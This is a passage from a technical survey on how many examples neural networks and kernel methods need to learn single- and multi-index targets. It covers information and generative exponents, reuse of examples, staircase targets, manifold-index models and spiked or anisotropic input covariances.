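steps to double. If $k\ge3$, later doublings are faster because the pull grows with $a$. If $k=2$, every doubling takes about $d$ steps, and the number of doublings adds a factor of $\log d$.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved that online SGD needs about $d$ examples for $k=1$, $d\log d$ for $k=2$ and $d^{k-1}$ for $k\ge3$, and that these numbers suffice up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm rescales the weights after every step, and they assume that the starting overlap is positive, which happens half the time. Once the overlap reaches a fixed size, the algorithm needs only about $d$ more examples, so for $k\ge2$ it uses almost all the data in the initial search. The rescaling does not seem to be the reason it needs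 so many examples, since *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound of roughly $d^{k-1}$ steps for ordinary SGD on two-layer networks too.

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) showed in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that one-pass SGD on a smoothed loss needs only about $d^{k/2}$ examples. This matches a lower bound for methods that use the outputs only through their correlations with functions of the input.

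### A cubic target in 1,000 dimensions

Take the target $z^3-3z$ with $z=\langle u,x\rangle$ and $d=1{,}000$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample complexities are as follows.

| Method | Order of growth | Examples for $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | $d^3$ | $10^9$ |
| One-pass SGD | $d^2$ | $10^6$ |
| One-pass SGD on a smoothed loss | $d^{3/2}$ | $3\times10^4$ |
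| Methods that reuse examples or transform outputs | $d$ | $10^3$ |

The constants can matter. For the kernel, counting monomials gives 167 million instead of a billion. Noise in the outputs makes learning harder for the kernel, and Shang and colleagues quote a lower bound of $\tau^2d^k/n$ on the error of fixed-kernel methods, where $\tau^2$ is the noise variance.

The result in the last row is possible even though the cubic has no linear part and the first gradient averages to zero, because the outputs contain more information than their correlation with $x$. The cubic stays between $-2$ and $2$ when $z$ does, so an output above 2 can occur only if $z>2$, and an output below $-2$ only if $z<-2$. One can estimate $u$ by keeping the examples with outputs outside this interval, reversing the sign of the inputs with negative outputs, and averaging the resulting inputs.

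About 4.6% of examples qualify. After the sign change, their inputs have an average component of 2.37 along $u$. With 1,000 examples, about 46 qualify, and the noise in their average has length about $\sqrt{1000/46}\approx4.7$. The overlap between the estimate and $u$ is then about 0.45, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. With 10,000 examples, the overlap rises to about 0.85.

This procedure replaces the output $y$ with $T(y)$, which is $1$ if $y > 2$, $-1$ if $y < -2$ and $0$ otherwise. The new target has information exponent 1. The generative exponent of a target is the smallest information exponent that can be achieved by transforming its output. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the generative exponent of a polynomial link function is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. An even link function gives the same output for $z$ and $-z$, as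 does every transformation of it, so none of these transformations can have a linear part.

### Why reusing an example transforms its output

Ordinary gradient descent does not apply a transformation $T$ explicitly, but it can have a similar effect when it visits the same example twice. The first step on an example $(x,y)$ adds about $\eta y\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)x$ to the weights. On the second visit, the neuron receives

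$$\langle w,x\rangle+\eta\,y\,\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\|x\|^2$$

instead of $\langle w,x\rangle$, where $\|x\|^2\approx d$. If $\eta$ is about $1/d$, the shift is comparable to $y$. The second gradient is $y$ times a nonlinear function of this shifted value, so it depends on $y$ in a nonlinear way. On a fresh example, with the network's output still near zero, the gradient is simply proportional to $y$.

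This also explains why the step size matters. If $\eta$ is much smaller than $1/d$, the shift is negligible and the second visit adds little information. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds a transition of this kind. With suitable settings, SGD that reuses its batches learns any polynomial single-index target from about $d$ examples, up to logarithms. Otherwise, the information exponent again determines how many examples are needed.

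*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves a similar result for two-layer networks. Some targets that are not polynomials have a generative exponent $k^*$ greater than 2. A broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data needs about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples to learn these targets. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives gradient-based procedures for training two-layer networks that need only about this many examples, up to logarithmic factors. Its experiments with $k^*=4$ show a sample complexity of about $d^2$, as predicted. The procedures perturb the weights during training, so they are not plain gradient descent.

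### Staircases and leaps with several directions

When a target depends on several hidden directions, finding one can make the others easier to find. Write $z_i=\langle u_i,x\rangle$ and consider the target $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$. At first, only $z_1$ is linearly correlated with the output. But once a network has found $u_1$, it can compare outputs at similar values of $z_1$. For fixed $z_1=c$, averaging the target over $z_3$ gives $c+cz_2$, which is linear in $z_2$, so the network can find $u_2$. It can then find $u_3$ in the same way. Such a target has a staircase structure, because each term introduces one new direction. A kernel still needs about $d^3$ examples to fit the cubic term.

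The target $z_1z_2z_3$ has no such structure. Neither the individual coordinates nor their pairwise products correlate with it, so the network has to learn all three directions at once from a degree-3 correlation. If $z_1$ is added to the target, the network can find $u_1$ first and then needs only a degree-2 correlation to find the other two directions.

The information leap generalizes the information exponent to such cases. It is defined by a procedure that starts with no known directions. Each step finds the lowest degree at which a polynomial in the unknown directions correlates with the output, where the correlation may depend on the directions already known. The step then adds all the directions this reveals to the known ones, and the procedure repeats until all directions are known. The information leap is the largest degree found at any step. It is 1 for the staircase above, 2 for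 $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$ and 3 for $z_1z_2z_3$.

Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, define the generative leap in the same way, but allow arbitrary transformations of the output that can also depend on the known directions. The generative leap is never larger than the information leap. For example, squaring $z_1z_2z_3$ gives a target that correlates with $z_1^2-1$, so the generative leap of $z_1z_2z_3$ is 2. If the output is only the sign of $z_1z_2z_3$, the generative leap remains 3, because the output has just two values and every transformation of it is linear.

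Damian and colleagues (2025) prove that methods based on low-degree polynomials of the data need about $d^{\max(1,k^*/2)}$ examples, where $k^*$ is the generative leap. This suggests, but does not prove, that all fast algorithms need that many. They also give an algorithm, not a neural network, that attains this number without knowing the link function. It finds the directions one group at a time from the leading eigenvectors of suitable matrices. For the sign of a product of four coordinates, $k^*=4$, and even this algorithm needs on the order of a million examples when $d=1{,}000$. For polynomials, piecewise linear functions and intersections of half-spaces, $k^*$ is at most 2, so about $d$ examples are enough.

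### Two-layer networks that need about $d$ examples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can also learn many multi-index targets from about $d$ examples, in about $d^2$ computational steps. Reading $d$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each already takes $d^2$ steps, so the running time is essentially optimal too.

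The first-layer weights start out very small, and pairs of neurons with opposite output weights cancel, so the network's initial output is zero. While the output remains small, each gradient step approximately multiplies a neuron's weights by the matrix

$$\widehat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T(y_i)\,x_ix_i^{\mathsf T},$$

where $T$ depends on the loss function. Repeated multiplication by a matrix strengthens the directions with large eigenvalues. Scale the loss so that the eigenvalues for the hidden directions lie between $1/\kappa$ and 1. The other eigenvalues come from sampling noise and have size about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

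A random starting vector of unit length has a component of about $1/\sqrt d$ along each hidden direction. After $t$ steps, the weakest of these components is about $\kappa^{-t}/\sqrt d$, while the noise is about $(d/n)^{t/2}$. The signal is at least as large as the noise if

$$n\ge\kappa^2d^{1+1/t}.$$

For $d=1{,}000$ and $\kappa=1$, this means a million examples with one step, about 32,000 with two and 10,000 with three. But when $\kappa>1$, training the first layer for too long makes all neurons line up with the strongest direction, and the network loses the weaker ones. The best number of steps grows like $\sqrt{\log d}$.

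The theorem assumes a polynomial link function of fixed degree and requires a single transformation $T$ to reveal all the hidden directions at degree 2. It therefore excludes targets where the network must find some directions before it can detect others, even when the outputs are transformed. The figure of "about $d$" examples omits factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$ but can be enormous in practice. For a quadratic target with $\kappa=2$ and $d=1{,}000$, the stated sample size is about 15 million times an unspecified constant, and the stated width is about $10^{29}$ neurons.

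Experiments suggest that real networks need far less. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with only four neurons on a target of this kind, using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. They measured the smallest exponent $\alpha$ for which $d^\alpha$ examples were enough and found that it fell towards 1 as $d$ increased, although they did not test exponents below 1.1.

A second experiment shows the effect of the loss function. The target was the sum of fourth-degree Hermite polynomials in two coordinates, which has information exponent 4 but generative exponent 2. With the squared error, $T(y)$ is proportional to $y$ and the relevant matrix contains no signal. The network found neither direction, even with $80d$ examples. With the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, it found at least one once $n$ exceeded about $20d$. This threshold was the same for $d=200$, 300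 and 500.

### One pass or many

Reusing each example twice cannot lower the exponent for an even target such as $z^2$, whose generative exponent is already 2. One-pass SGD needs about $d\log d$ examples to learn it, $\log d$ times the minimum. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, asked whether using the whole dataset at every step removes the factor of $\log d$.

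For the plain quadratic the answer is no, at least when training maximizes the correlation between the neuron's output and the target while keeping the weights at unit length. Training then converges to the leading eigenvector of a matrix like $\widehat\Sigma$ with $T(y)=y$. Among $n$ examples, the largest output is of order $\log n$, and this one example contributes an eigenvalue of order $(d\log n)/n$. If $n$ is below about $d\log d$, this eigenvalue exceeds the signal, and extreme examples determine the direction to which the weights converge.

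Truncating the quadratic, so that large values of $z$ no longer produce large outputs, solves the problem. Full-batch training needs only about $d$ examples to obtain a useful overlap, while one-pass SGD on the same truncated target still needs $d\log d$ with the step sizes that the lower bound covers. With the squared error and small initial weights, full-batch gradient descent recovers $u$ exactly, up to sign, from about $d$ examples in about $\log d$ steps. These results assume a single neuron that already has the correct link function. The advantage is also modest, a factor of about $\log d$, which is only about 7 for $d=1{,}000$.

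### The objection to training layers separately

Many proofs for wider networks assume that the layers are trained one after the other, whereas in practice people train them together. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, train the first layer on half of the data, choose new random biases, and then train the output weights on the other half. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) analyses an even simpler version, in which the first layer takes a single gradient step before the output weights are fitted. Training the layers separately makes the mathematics easier because fitting the output weights is a convex problem once the first layer is fixed, and the fresh data is independent of the features.

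Training the two layers separately is enough to show that feature learning causes the advantage over kernels. The second stage is itself regression on fixed features, and it succeeds because the first stage has turned those features towards the hidden directions. But such a proof does not guarantee that ordinary training, which updates both layers together, would find the same directions. If the output weights grow too early, the network's output moves away from zero and the argument about repeated multiplication no longer applies.

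Some evidence suggests that the separation is not essential. The single-neuron results do not need it because there is no output layer to train, although those networks are given the link function in advance. Zhang and colleagues also discuss concurrent work by Montanari and Wang (2026), who study standard gradient descent on two-layer networks and calculate the ratio $n/d$ at which it begins to detect the hard directions. That analysis does not show that the network recovers all directions or learns the target. A theorem guaranteeing small final error under ordinary training for generic multi-index targets would answer the objection more fully.

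### The Manifold-Index Model

In an index model, the output depends on the same few directions everywhere. Suppose the inputs fill a ring around a circle in the plane and the output depends smoothly on the angle. At each point, only movement around the circle changes the output, but the direction of this movement varies from point to point, so an index model needs both dimensions of the plane even though the angle alone determines the output. For a curve that bends through hundreds of directions, an index model would need hundreds of dimensions.

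The Manifold-Index Model of Wu and Maggioni covers such targets. The inputs fill a tube around an unknown $m$-dimensional manifold, and the tube is narrow enough that each input has a unique nearest point on the manifold. The expected output depends only on this point. The model is an ordinary multi-index model if the manifold is flat, while curvature replaces the fixed subspace of relevant directions with a tangent space that changes from point to point. The inputs need not be isotropic, but they fill all $d$ dimensions, so one cannot infer the tangent space from the shape of a small cloud of inputs.

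Their estimator, MANOR, uses the outputs to find the tangent spaces. It first groups nearby inputs that have similar outputs. Within each group, the inputs vary little along the manifold but widely across the tube, which gives a first estimate of the tangent space. MANOR then fits linear functions locally and combines their slopes to refine the estimate. Finally, it predicts from neighbourhoods that are narrow along the manifold but extend across the whole tube. A neighbourhood of width $b$ along the manifold contains about $nb^m$ examples, as if the data lay on the manifold.

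The squared error falls like $n^{-4/(m+4)}$, up to logarithms, which is the usual rate for a twice-differentiable function of $m$ variables. The constants grow only polynomially with $d$ if the manifold's geometry stays comparable as $d$ grows. The theorem requires bounded noise and limits on the manifold's curvature relative to the width of the tube. It also requires at least as many outputs as the manifold has dimensions, because the gradients of the outputs must together span the tangent space, so with a single output it covers only curves.

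MANOR is not a neural network, and its guarantee does not extend to networks trained by gradient descent. The analysis of the first gradient relied on one vector $u$ shared by all inputs. On a curved manifold, the relevant directions differ between inputs, and averaging the gradient over the dataset may cancel them. On the ring, for example, the tangent directions at opposite points of the circle are opposed.

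## Spiked covariates: when the informative directions also carry the most variance

If the inputs are not isotropic, the directions that affect the output may also have more variance than the rest. The input distribution then carries information about the target, which benefits a kernel method even though it learns no features. Whether a neural network still needs far fewer examples than a kernel method depends on how unequal the variances are.

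### The model

Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) study this case with the spiked covariates model, which divides the input space into two perpendicular parts. The signal subspace has $m$ dimensions and the noise subspace has the other $d-m$. In coordinates that follow this division, an input is

$$x=(z,\xi),\qquad z\in\mathbb{R}^m,\quad \xi\in\mathbb{R}^{d-m}.$$

Each signal coordinate in $z$ has variance $r^2\ge1$, each noise coordinate in $\xi$ has variance 1, and the target depends only on $z$. The vectors $z$ and $\xi$ are independent and each uniform on its own sphere, but in high dimension the inputs behave much like Gaussian inputs with the same variances.

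The model sets $m=d^\eta$ and $r^2=d^\kappa$, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\kappa=0$ the inputs are isotropic. As $\kappa$ increases, the signal subspace carries a growing share of the variance, but the noise coordinates still vary, so the inputs do not lie on a low-dimensional set. The target is low-dimensional for every $\kappa$, but the variance is concentrated in the signal subspace only when $\kappa$ is large.

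### The effective dimension

For a rotation-invariant kernel, the sample complexity depends on the effective dimension

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\max\!\left(m,\frac{d}{r^2}\right).$$

Ghorbani and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target up to degree $\ell$ when $n$ is somewhat above $d_{\text{eff}}^\ell$ but below $d_{\text{eff}}^{\ell+1}$. This is the theorem for isotropic data with $d_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $d$. The result holds for every target that depends only on the signal and for any ridge penalty that stays bounded as $d$ grows. The kernel must be a smooth function of the inner product, with positive coefficients in its power series up to degree $\ell$.

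Take $d=1{,}024$ and $m=16$, so $\eta=0.4$, and a target of degree 2. The theorem gives the following orders of magnitude.

| $\kappa$ | Signal variance $r^2$ | Signal's share of total variance | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | Examples for degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6% | 1,024 | 1,050,000 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 11% | 128 | 16,400 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 50% | 16 | 256 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 89% | 16 | 256 |

At $\kappa=0.3$, the signal subspace still carries only a ninth of the variance, yet the kernel needs 64 times fewer examples than on isotropic data. The effective dimension reaches $m$ at $\kappa=0.6$, where the signal and the noise have the same total variance. From there on, the kernel does about as well as one restricted to the signal subspace. More signal variance does not help, because the kernel still has to learn a function of 16 variables, which takes about 65,500 examples for a degree-4 target.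 A network could still need fewer if the target had further structure within the signal subspace, for example if it depended on only one of the 16 directions.

Strictly, the theorem describes the limit of large $d$ with fixed exponents. A constant ratio of variances, such as $r^2=8$ for every $d$, would not change the power of $d$ in the sample complexity. At $d=1{,}024$, however, a factor of 64 matters whether we attribute it to a power of $d$ or to a constant.

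### Why extra variance helps a kernel

The kernel depends on the inner product of two inputs, which is the sum of a signal part and a noise part:

$$\langle x,x'\rangle=\langle z,z'\rangle+\langle\xi,\xi'\rangle.$$

Let $R=mr^2+d-m$ be the squared length of an input, and write the kernel as a power series in $\langle x,x'\rangle/R$. The term of degree $\ell$ contains every product of $\ell$ signal coordinates. If we rescale these products to variance one, each has weight about $(r^2/R)^\ell$, because every coordinate contributes a factor $r$ from $x$ and another from $x'$. Up to a factor of two, $R$ is the larger of $mr^2$ and $d$, so $r^2/R$ is about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$ and the weight is about $d_{\text{eff}}^{-\ell}$.

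Kernel ridge regression is penalized linear regression on such features, and it can fit a feature of weight $q$ once $nq$ exceeds the penalty. A penalty remains even if $\lambda=0$, because terms of high degree contribute a constant to the similarity of an input with itself but almost nothing to the similarity of two different inputs, which are nearly perpendicular. These terms therefore add a constant to the diagonal of the matrix $K_n$, as a ridge penalty does. The degree-$\ell$ features have weight of order $d_{\text{eff}}^{-\ell}$, so the kernel fits the degree-$\ell$ part of the signal once $n$ exceeds about $d_{\text{eff}}^\ell$.

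By the same argument, the informative directions must be the ones with large variance. A direction with variance $v$ has weight $v/R$, so increasing the variance of other directions raises $R$ and makes this one harder to learn.

### Random features, tangent models and the best network

Ghorbani and colleagues also ask how many neurons a two-layer model needs when data is unlimited. They compare random features with a tangent model, which fixes the random first-layer weights $w_i$ and fits

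$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N\langle s_i,x\rangle\,\sigma'(\langle w_i,x\rangle).$$

This is the first-layer part of the linear approximation behind lazy training. Each neuron has a vector $s_i$ of $d$ adjustable numbers instead of a single output weight.

Random features need about $d_{\text{eff}}^\ell$ neurons to fit the degree-$\ell$ part of the target. The tangent model can fit degree $\ell+1$ with that many neurons, because the factor $\langle s_i,x\rangle$ raises the degree by one. If a network's first-layer weights can take the best possible values, about $m^\ell$ neurons are enough for degree $\ell+1$, whatever the value of $\kappa$. For the quadratic target in 1,024 dimensions, these estimates give the following numbers of neurons.

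| $\kappa$ | Random features | Tangent model | Network with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,050,000 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 16,400 | 128 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 256 | 16 | 16 |

The tangent model looks small only if we count neurons, because each neuron has $d$ parameters. At $\kappa=0.3$ the model has 131,000 parameters, compared with 16,400 for random features. Effectively, only about $N d_{\text{eff}}$ of its $Nd$ parameters matter.

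Random weights are inefficient because they mostly respond to noise. If $w$ is a random unit vector, the signal accounts for the same share of the variance of $\langle w,x\rangle$ as of the inputs themselves, which is 1.6% at $\kappa=0$ and half at $\kappa=0.6$. A network can place all its weights in the signal subspace and so ignore the noise. It can then imitate a tangent model in only $m$ dimensions, because the difference between two neurons with almost equal weights is

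$$\frac{\sigma(\langle w+\varepsilon s,x\rangle)-\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)}{\varepsilon}\approx\langle s,x\rangle\,\sigma'(\langle w,x\rangle).$$

The variance of the signal does not affect how well the best network performs, because multiplying the signal part of every weight vector by $1/r$ cancels the signal's scaling.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that this bound comes from the tangent model and may be loose, so networks could do much better. The reviewer also noted that the theorems assume smooth nonlinearities, whereas the experiments use the ReLU. A more important limitation for sample complexity is that the result concerns the best approximation, so it guarantees that good weights exist but not that training finds them from a limited number of examples.

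### Synthetic experiments

To test the theory, Ghorbani and colleagues generated data with $d=1{,}024$, $m=16$ and values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.9. Their target was the sum of three equally large parts, of degrees 2, 3 and 4. Each part combined products of neighbouring signal coordinates, such as $z_1z_2$ or $z_1z_2z_3$, with random coefficients. A perfect fit of the quadratic part alone would leave two thirds of the target's squared size unexplained, and a perfect fit up to degree 3 would leave one third.

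In the first experiment, the researchers used about a million training examples and varied the number of neurons. Fully trained networks had much lower error than either random features or tangent models with the same number of parameters. The errors of the two fixed-feature models depended strongly on $\kappa$. But when they plotted each model's error against the logarithm of the effective number of parameters, divided by $\log d_{\text{eff}}$, the curves for different $\kappa$ nearly coincided.

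For the largest tangent models on isotropic inputs, the number of neurons was probably not the only limit, although the large sample was meant to ensure that it was. A million examples is only about $d^2$, barely enough for a kernel to learn the quadratic part. Ghorbani and colleagues conjecture that the smaller of $n$ and the effective number of parameters determines the error.

The second experiment varied $n$ from 50 to 100,000 and compared the tangent kernel with trained networks of 4,096 neurons. According to the theorem, the kernel should learn almost nothing on isotropic inputs, because the target has no linear part and 100,000 examples are far fewer than the million it needs for degree 2. For $\kappa\ge0.6$, it should be able to learn even the degree-4 part. The measured errors agreed well with the theory. The kernel's error fell to that of the best degree-$\ell$ polynomial at roughly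 $n=d_{\text{eff}}^\ell$, and the curves for different $\kappa$ again nearly coincided after rescaling.

The networks had substantially lower error than the kernel, but their error also rose as $\kappa$ fell, though more slowly. The approximation theorem does not predict this rise, since the best network is equally good at every $\kappa$. Ghorbani and colleagues did not explain it. A likely reason is that training has to find the signal subspace from random initial weights, which is harder when the signal has less variance.

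In a poster on the same work, Ghorbani and colleagues described guarantees for networks trained by gradient descent as "currently out of reach". They gave a construction in which principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the directions of greatest variance and a network then learns from the projected inputs. Its sample complexity depends on $m$ instead of $d$. But a kernel applied to the same projected inputs would have the same advantage, so this construction does not show that feature learning helps.

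### One spike and a trained network

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, in *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* (2023), analysed actual training in a simpler version of the model. The inputs are Gaussian with variance $1+\rho$ in one direction $u$, the spike, and variance 1 in all others. The target depends only on this direction:

$$f_*(x)=g\!\left(\frac{\langle u,x\rangle}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right),\qquad \rho=d^\beta,\quad 0\le\beta<1.$$

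The link function $g$ is a polynomial of degree $p$ with information exponent $k$, the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient in its Hermite expansion. The number of examples $n$ is proportional to $d$. Ba and colleagues ask how large the spike must be for a method to reach any desired error when the fixed ratio $n/d$ is large enough.

For kernel ridge regression, the threshold is $\beta=1-1/p$, because the effective dimension is now about $d/\rho=d^{1-\beta}$. The kernel needs $d^{(1-\beta)p}$ examples to learn the highest-degree part of the target, and this number is at most of order $d$ only if $\beta\ge1-1/p$. Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the number of signal directions to grow with $d$.

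For a two-layer ReLU network, $\beta>1-1/k$ is sufficient. The training procedure takes one large gradient step on the first-layer weights and rescales each neuron so that its input $\langle w,x\rangle$ is typically of size one. It then fits the output weights by ridge regression on $n$ fresh examples. The width can be as small as any positive power of $d$.

The spike strengthens the first gradient step in two ways. Inputs are longer along $u$ by a factor of about $\sqrt\rho$, and the response of a random neuron is more strongly correlated with the variable that determines the output, by the same factor. If $a=\langle w,u\rangle\approx1/\sqrt d$ is the initial overlap, the average step has a component along $u$ of about

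$$\sqrt\rho\,(\sqrt\rho\,a)^{k-1}\approx\frac{\rho^{k/2}}{d^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

The sampling noise in the step has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is a constant here. So the step points mainly along $u$ if $\rho^k$ is much larger than $d^{k-1}$, that is, if $\beta>1-1/k$. Once the neurons respond to $u$, their random biases let the output layer fit $g$ as a function of one variable. Without the biases, some Hermite coefficients of the ReLU would also be zero, and the corresponding parts of the gradient would vanish.

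The link function $g=\mathrm{He}_2+\mathrm{He}_3$, up to the scaling of the two terms, has degree $p=3$ and information exponent $k=2$. The kernel therefore needs a spike of size $d^{2/3}$, and the network needs one somewhat larger than $d^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, these sizes are 100 and about 32 for $d=1{,}000$. Other link functions compare as follows.

| Link function | $p$ | $k$ | Spike needed by a kernel | Spike sufficient for the network |
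|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{He}_2$ | 2 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| $\mathrm{He}_3$ | 3 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| $\mathrm{He}_2+\mathrm{He}_3$ | 3 | 2 | 100 | 32 |
| $\mathrm{He}_1+\mathrm{He}_3$ | 3 | 1 | 100 | any positive power of $d$ |

In Ba and colleagues' experiments on all four link functions with $n=5d$, the boundary between success and failure followed the predicted powers of $d$. The network had an advantage only when the link function contained a lower-degree part that revealed the direction early. For $\mathrm{He}_2$ and $\mathrm{He}_3$, the network needed as large a spike as the kernel.

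This link may be specific to the training procedure, which takes only one gradient step on the first layer. Reusing examples over several steps might lower the requirement, as it does on isotropic data. Ba and colleagues prove that their condition is sufficient for networks, but they don't prove that it is necessary for every form of training.

The guarantee also assumes noiseless outputs and a spike exactly along the target's direction. Ba and colleagues note that one could then find the direction by PCA before fitting anything. They therefore prove an advantage over kernels applied to the raw inputs, not over every method that avoids neural networks.

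### Imperfect alignment and a failure of gradient descent

More generally, the spike's direction may only partly overlap with the target's. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) and *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) vary the size of the spike and its alignment with the target in linear networks, whose outputs are linear functions of the input. For nonlinear targets, *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a spike perfectly aligned with the target can make a common form of training fail entirely.

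They train a single ReLU neuron by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, and keep its weight vector at unit length. Apart from a constant, its squared error is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)\,y\big].$$

On isotropic data, the first term is the same for every unit vector, so training maximizes only the correlation in the second term. With a spike along $u$, turning $w$ towards $u$ increases both the neuron's response and the first term.

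Suppose the inputs are scaled so that the largest variance is one. For a small overlap $a$, the first term then increases like $a^2$, while the correlation increases like $\rho^{(k-1)/2}a^k$. At the typical starting overlap of $1/\sqrt d$, the penalty outweighs the reward if

$$\rho<d^{(k-2)/(k-1)}.$$

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that when $k>2$ and the spike is at most of this order, the overlap stays near $1/\sqrt d$ for all time with probability at least 0.99. They assume unlimited data, so more examples would not help. For $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$, the result covers spikes up to about 32, ignoring constants.

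Dividing the neuron's input by its standard deviation, much as batch normalization does, makes the first term constant again, so training can benefit from the spike. With a sufficiently large and well-aligned spike, slightly more than $d^3$ examples suffice for any information exponent, compared with about $d^k$ for the same kind of training on isotropic data. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix reduces this to slightly more than $d$ examples. If the spike is too small or too poorly aligned, the guarantee remains at $d^k$.

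### Plain stochastic gradient descent

Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) show in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* that training can also succeed without knowledge of the covariance. They drop the unit-length constraint and train one ReLU neuron by ordinary one-pass SGD with the loss $1-y\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the neuron's output. This loss rewards correlation with the target and lacks the term that caused the earlier failure.

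Their sample complexity depends on the ratio

$$D=\frac{\text{total variance of the inputs}}{\text{variance along }u}.$$

For isotropic inputs, $D=d$. If $u$ is the direction of a spike, then $D=(d+\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is close to the kernel's effective dimension, and the initial correlation between the neuron's response and the hidden variable is about $1/\sqrt D$. For an information exponent $k\ge3$, the bound is then roughly $D^{k-1}$ examples, which is the isotropic result with $d$ replaced by $D$. For $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$, a variance of 10 along $u$ reduces the bound from a million examples to about 10,000.

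The number of examples a kernel method needs also falls, from $d^p$ to about $D^p$. With a spike along the target's direction, the network's requirement therefore still has a smaller exponent, but the difference in the number of examples shrinks as $D$ falls.

In a simulation with $d=1{,}000$, 40,000 examples and the target $\mathrm{He}_2$, the neuron aligned with $u$ much faster when the variance along $u$ was seven times that of the other directions than when all variances were equal. The theorem assumes a bounded link function, a positive initial correlation, and a variance along $u$ comparable to the largest variance in the data. It guarantees that the neuron reaches a fixed overlap with $u$, not that a network learns the whole target.

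### Variances that decay gradually

Real data seldom has only two levels of variance. A common model gives the $j$-th direction a variance proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, so that the variance falls gradually. For inputs of this kind, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, proved for a particular kernel that the effective dimension governs the sample complexity. According to *Learning between the peaks* (2026), the effective dimension is the sum

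$$\sum_{j=1}^d j^{-\alpha},$$

which is the total variance divided by the largest. For $0<\alpha<1$ it grows with $d$, but more slowly than $d$ itself. The kernel's weights then form separate groups with gaps between them, so the usual theory, which assumes a smooth decay, does not describe the error accurately.

For $d=1{,}024$ and $\alpha=1/2$, the effective dimension is about 63, but this number does not apply to every target. By the earlier argument about weights, the relevant quantity for a given direction is the ratio of the total variance to that direction's own variance. This ratio is about 63 for the first direction and about 2,000 for the last, whose variance is 32 times smaller. A kernel would need roughly 4,000 examples to learn a quadratic function of the first coordinate and 4 million to learn one of the last, compared with about a million for either on isotropic data.

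Gradient descent has a similar trade-off. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies the target $\langle w_*,x\rangle^2$, where $w_*$ is a random vector with components in all directions. A single neuron with the correct quadratic form is trained by gradient flow on unlimited data, and the variances decay like $j^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$.

Training has three phases. In the first, the neuron's correlation with the target rises from near zero, and it rises faster for larger $\alpha$. With $d=1{,}000$ and a total variance of one, the correlation initially grows at a rate of 0.012 per unit of time on isotropic inputs, compared with more than 2.4 for $\alpha=2$. In the second phase, the predictions become accurate although the average squared error in the weights has hardly changed, because the neuron has learned only the few directions with large variance,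 which account for most of the output.

In the third phase, each remaining weight converges at a rate proportional to the variance of its direction. For $\alpha=2$, all but the first 24 directions have less variance than they would on isotropic inputs, so they converge more slowly, the last by a factor of about 1,600. These 976 directions together carry only about 2% of the variance, so the slow phase has little effect on predictions for similar inputs, but it matters if the aim is to recover $w_*$ or if the network will later receive inputs that vary more in those directions. The theorem covers training time but not the number of examples needed.

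### A large variance in the wrong direction

The most serious slowdown occurs when the dominant direction has no effect on the output. Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, consider the target $\langle u,x\rangle^2$ with a spike of variance $1+\rho$ perpendicular to $u$. They train a two-layer network with quadratic neurons,

$$f(x)=\sum_i\langle w_i,x\rangle^2,$$

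starting from small weights. To follow the training, they measure the sum of the neurons' squared weights along three kinds of directions: the signal $u$, the spike, and each of the remaining directions.

At first, all three sums grow exponentially, at rates of 24 for the signal, $8(1+\rho)$ for the spike and 8 for each remaining direction. The spike grows faster than the signal when the spike's variance exceeds 3. With $\rho=10$, its rate is 88. This happens because the outputs have mean 1 while the network starts near zero, and larger weights along the spike raise the average prediction fastest. Subtracting the mean from the outputs would remove this effect at the start of training.

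The network does recover, because the spike's contribution stops growing once it has raised the average prediction enough, and the signal gradually overtakes it. But the large variance also forces gradient descent to take small steps. Their theorem requires a step size of at most $1/(16(1+\rho))$, so its upper bound on the number of steps before the network aligns with the signal is of order $\rho\log d$.

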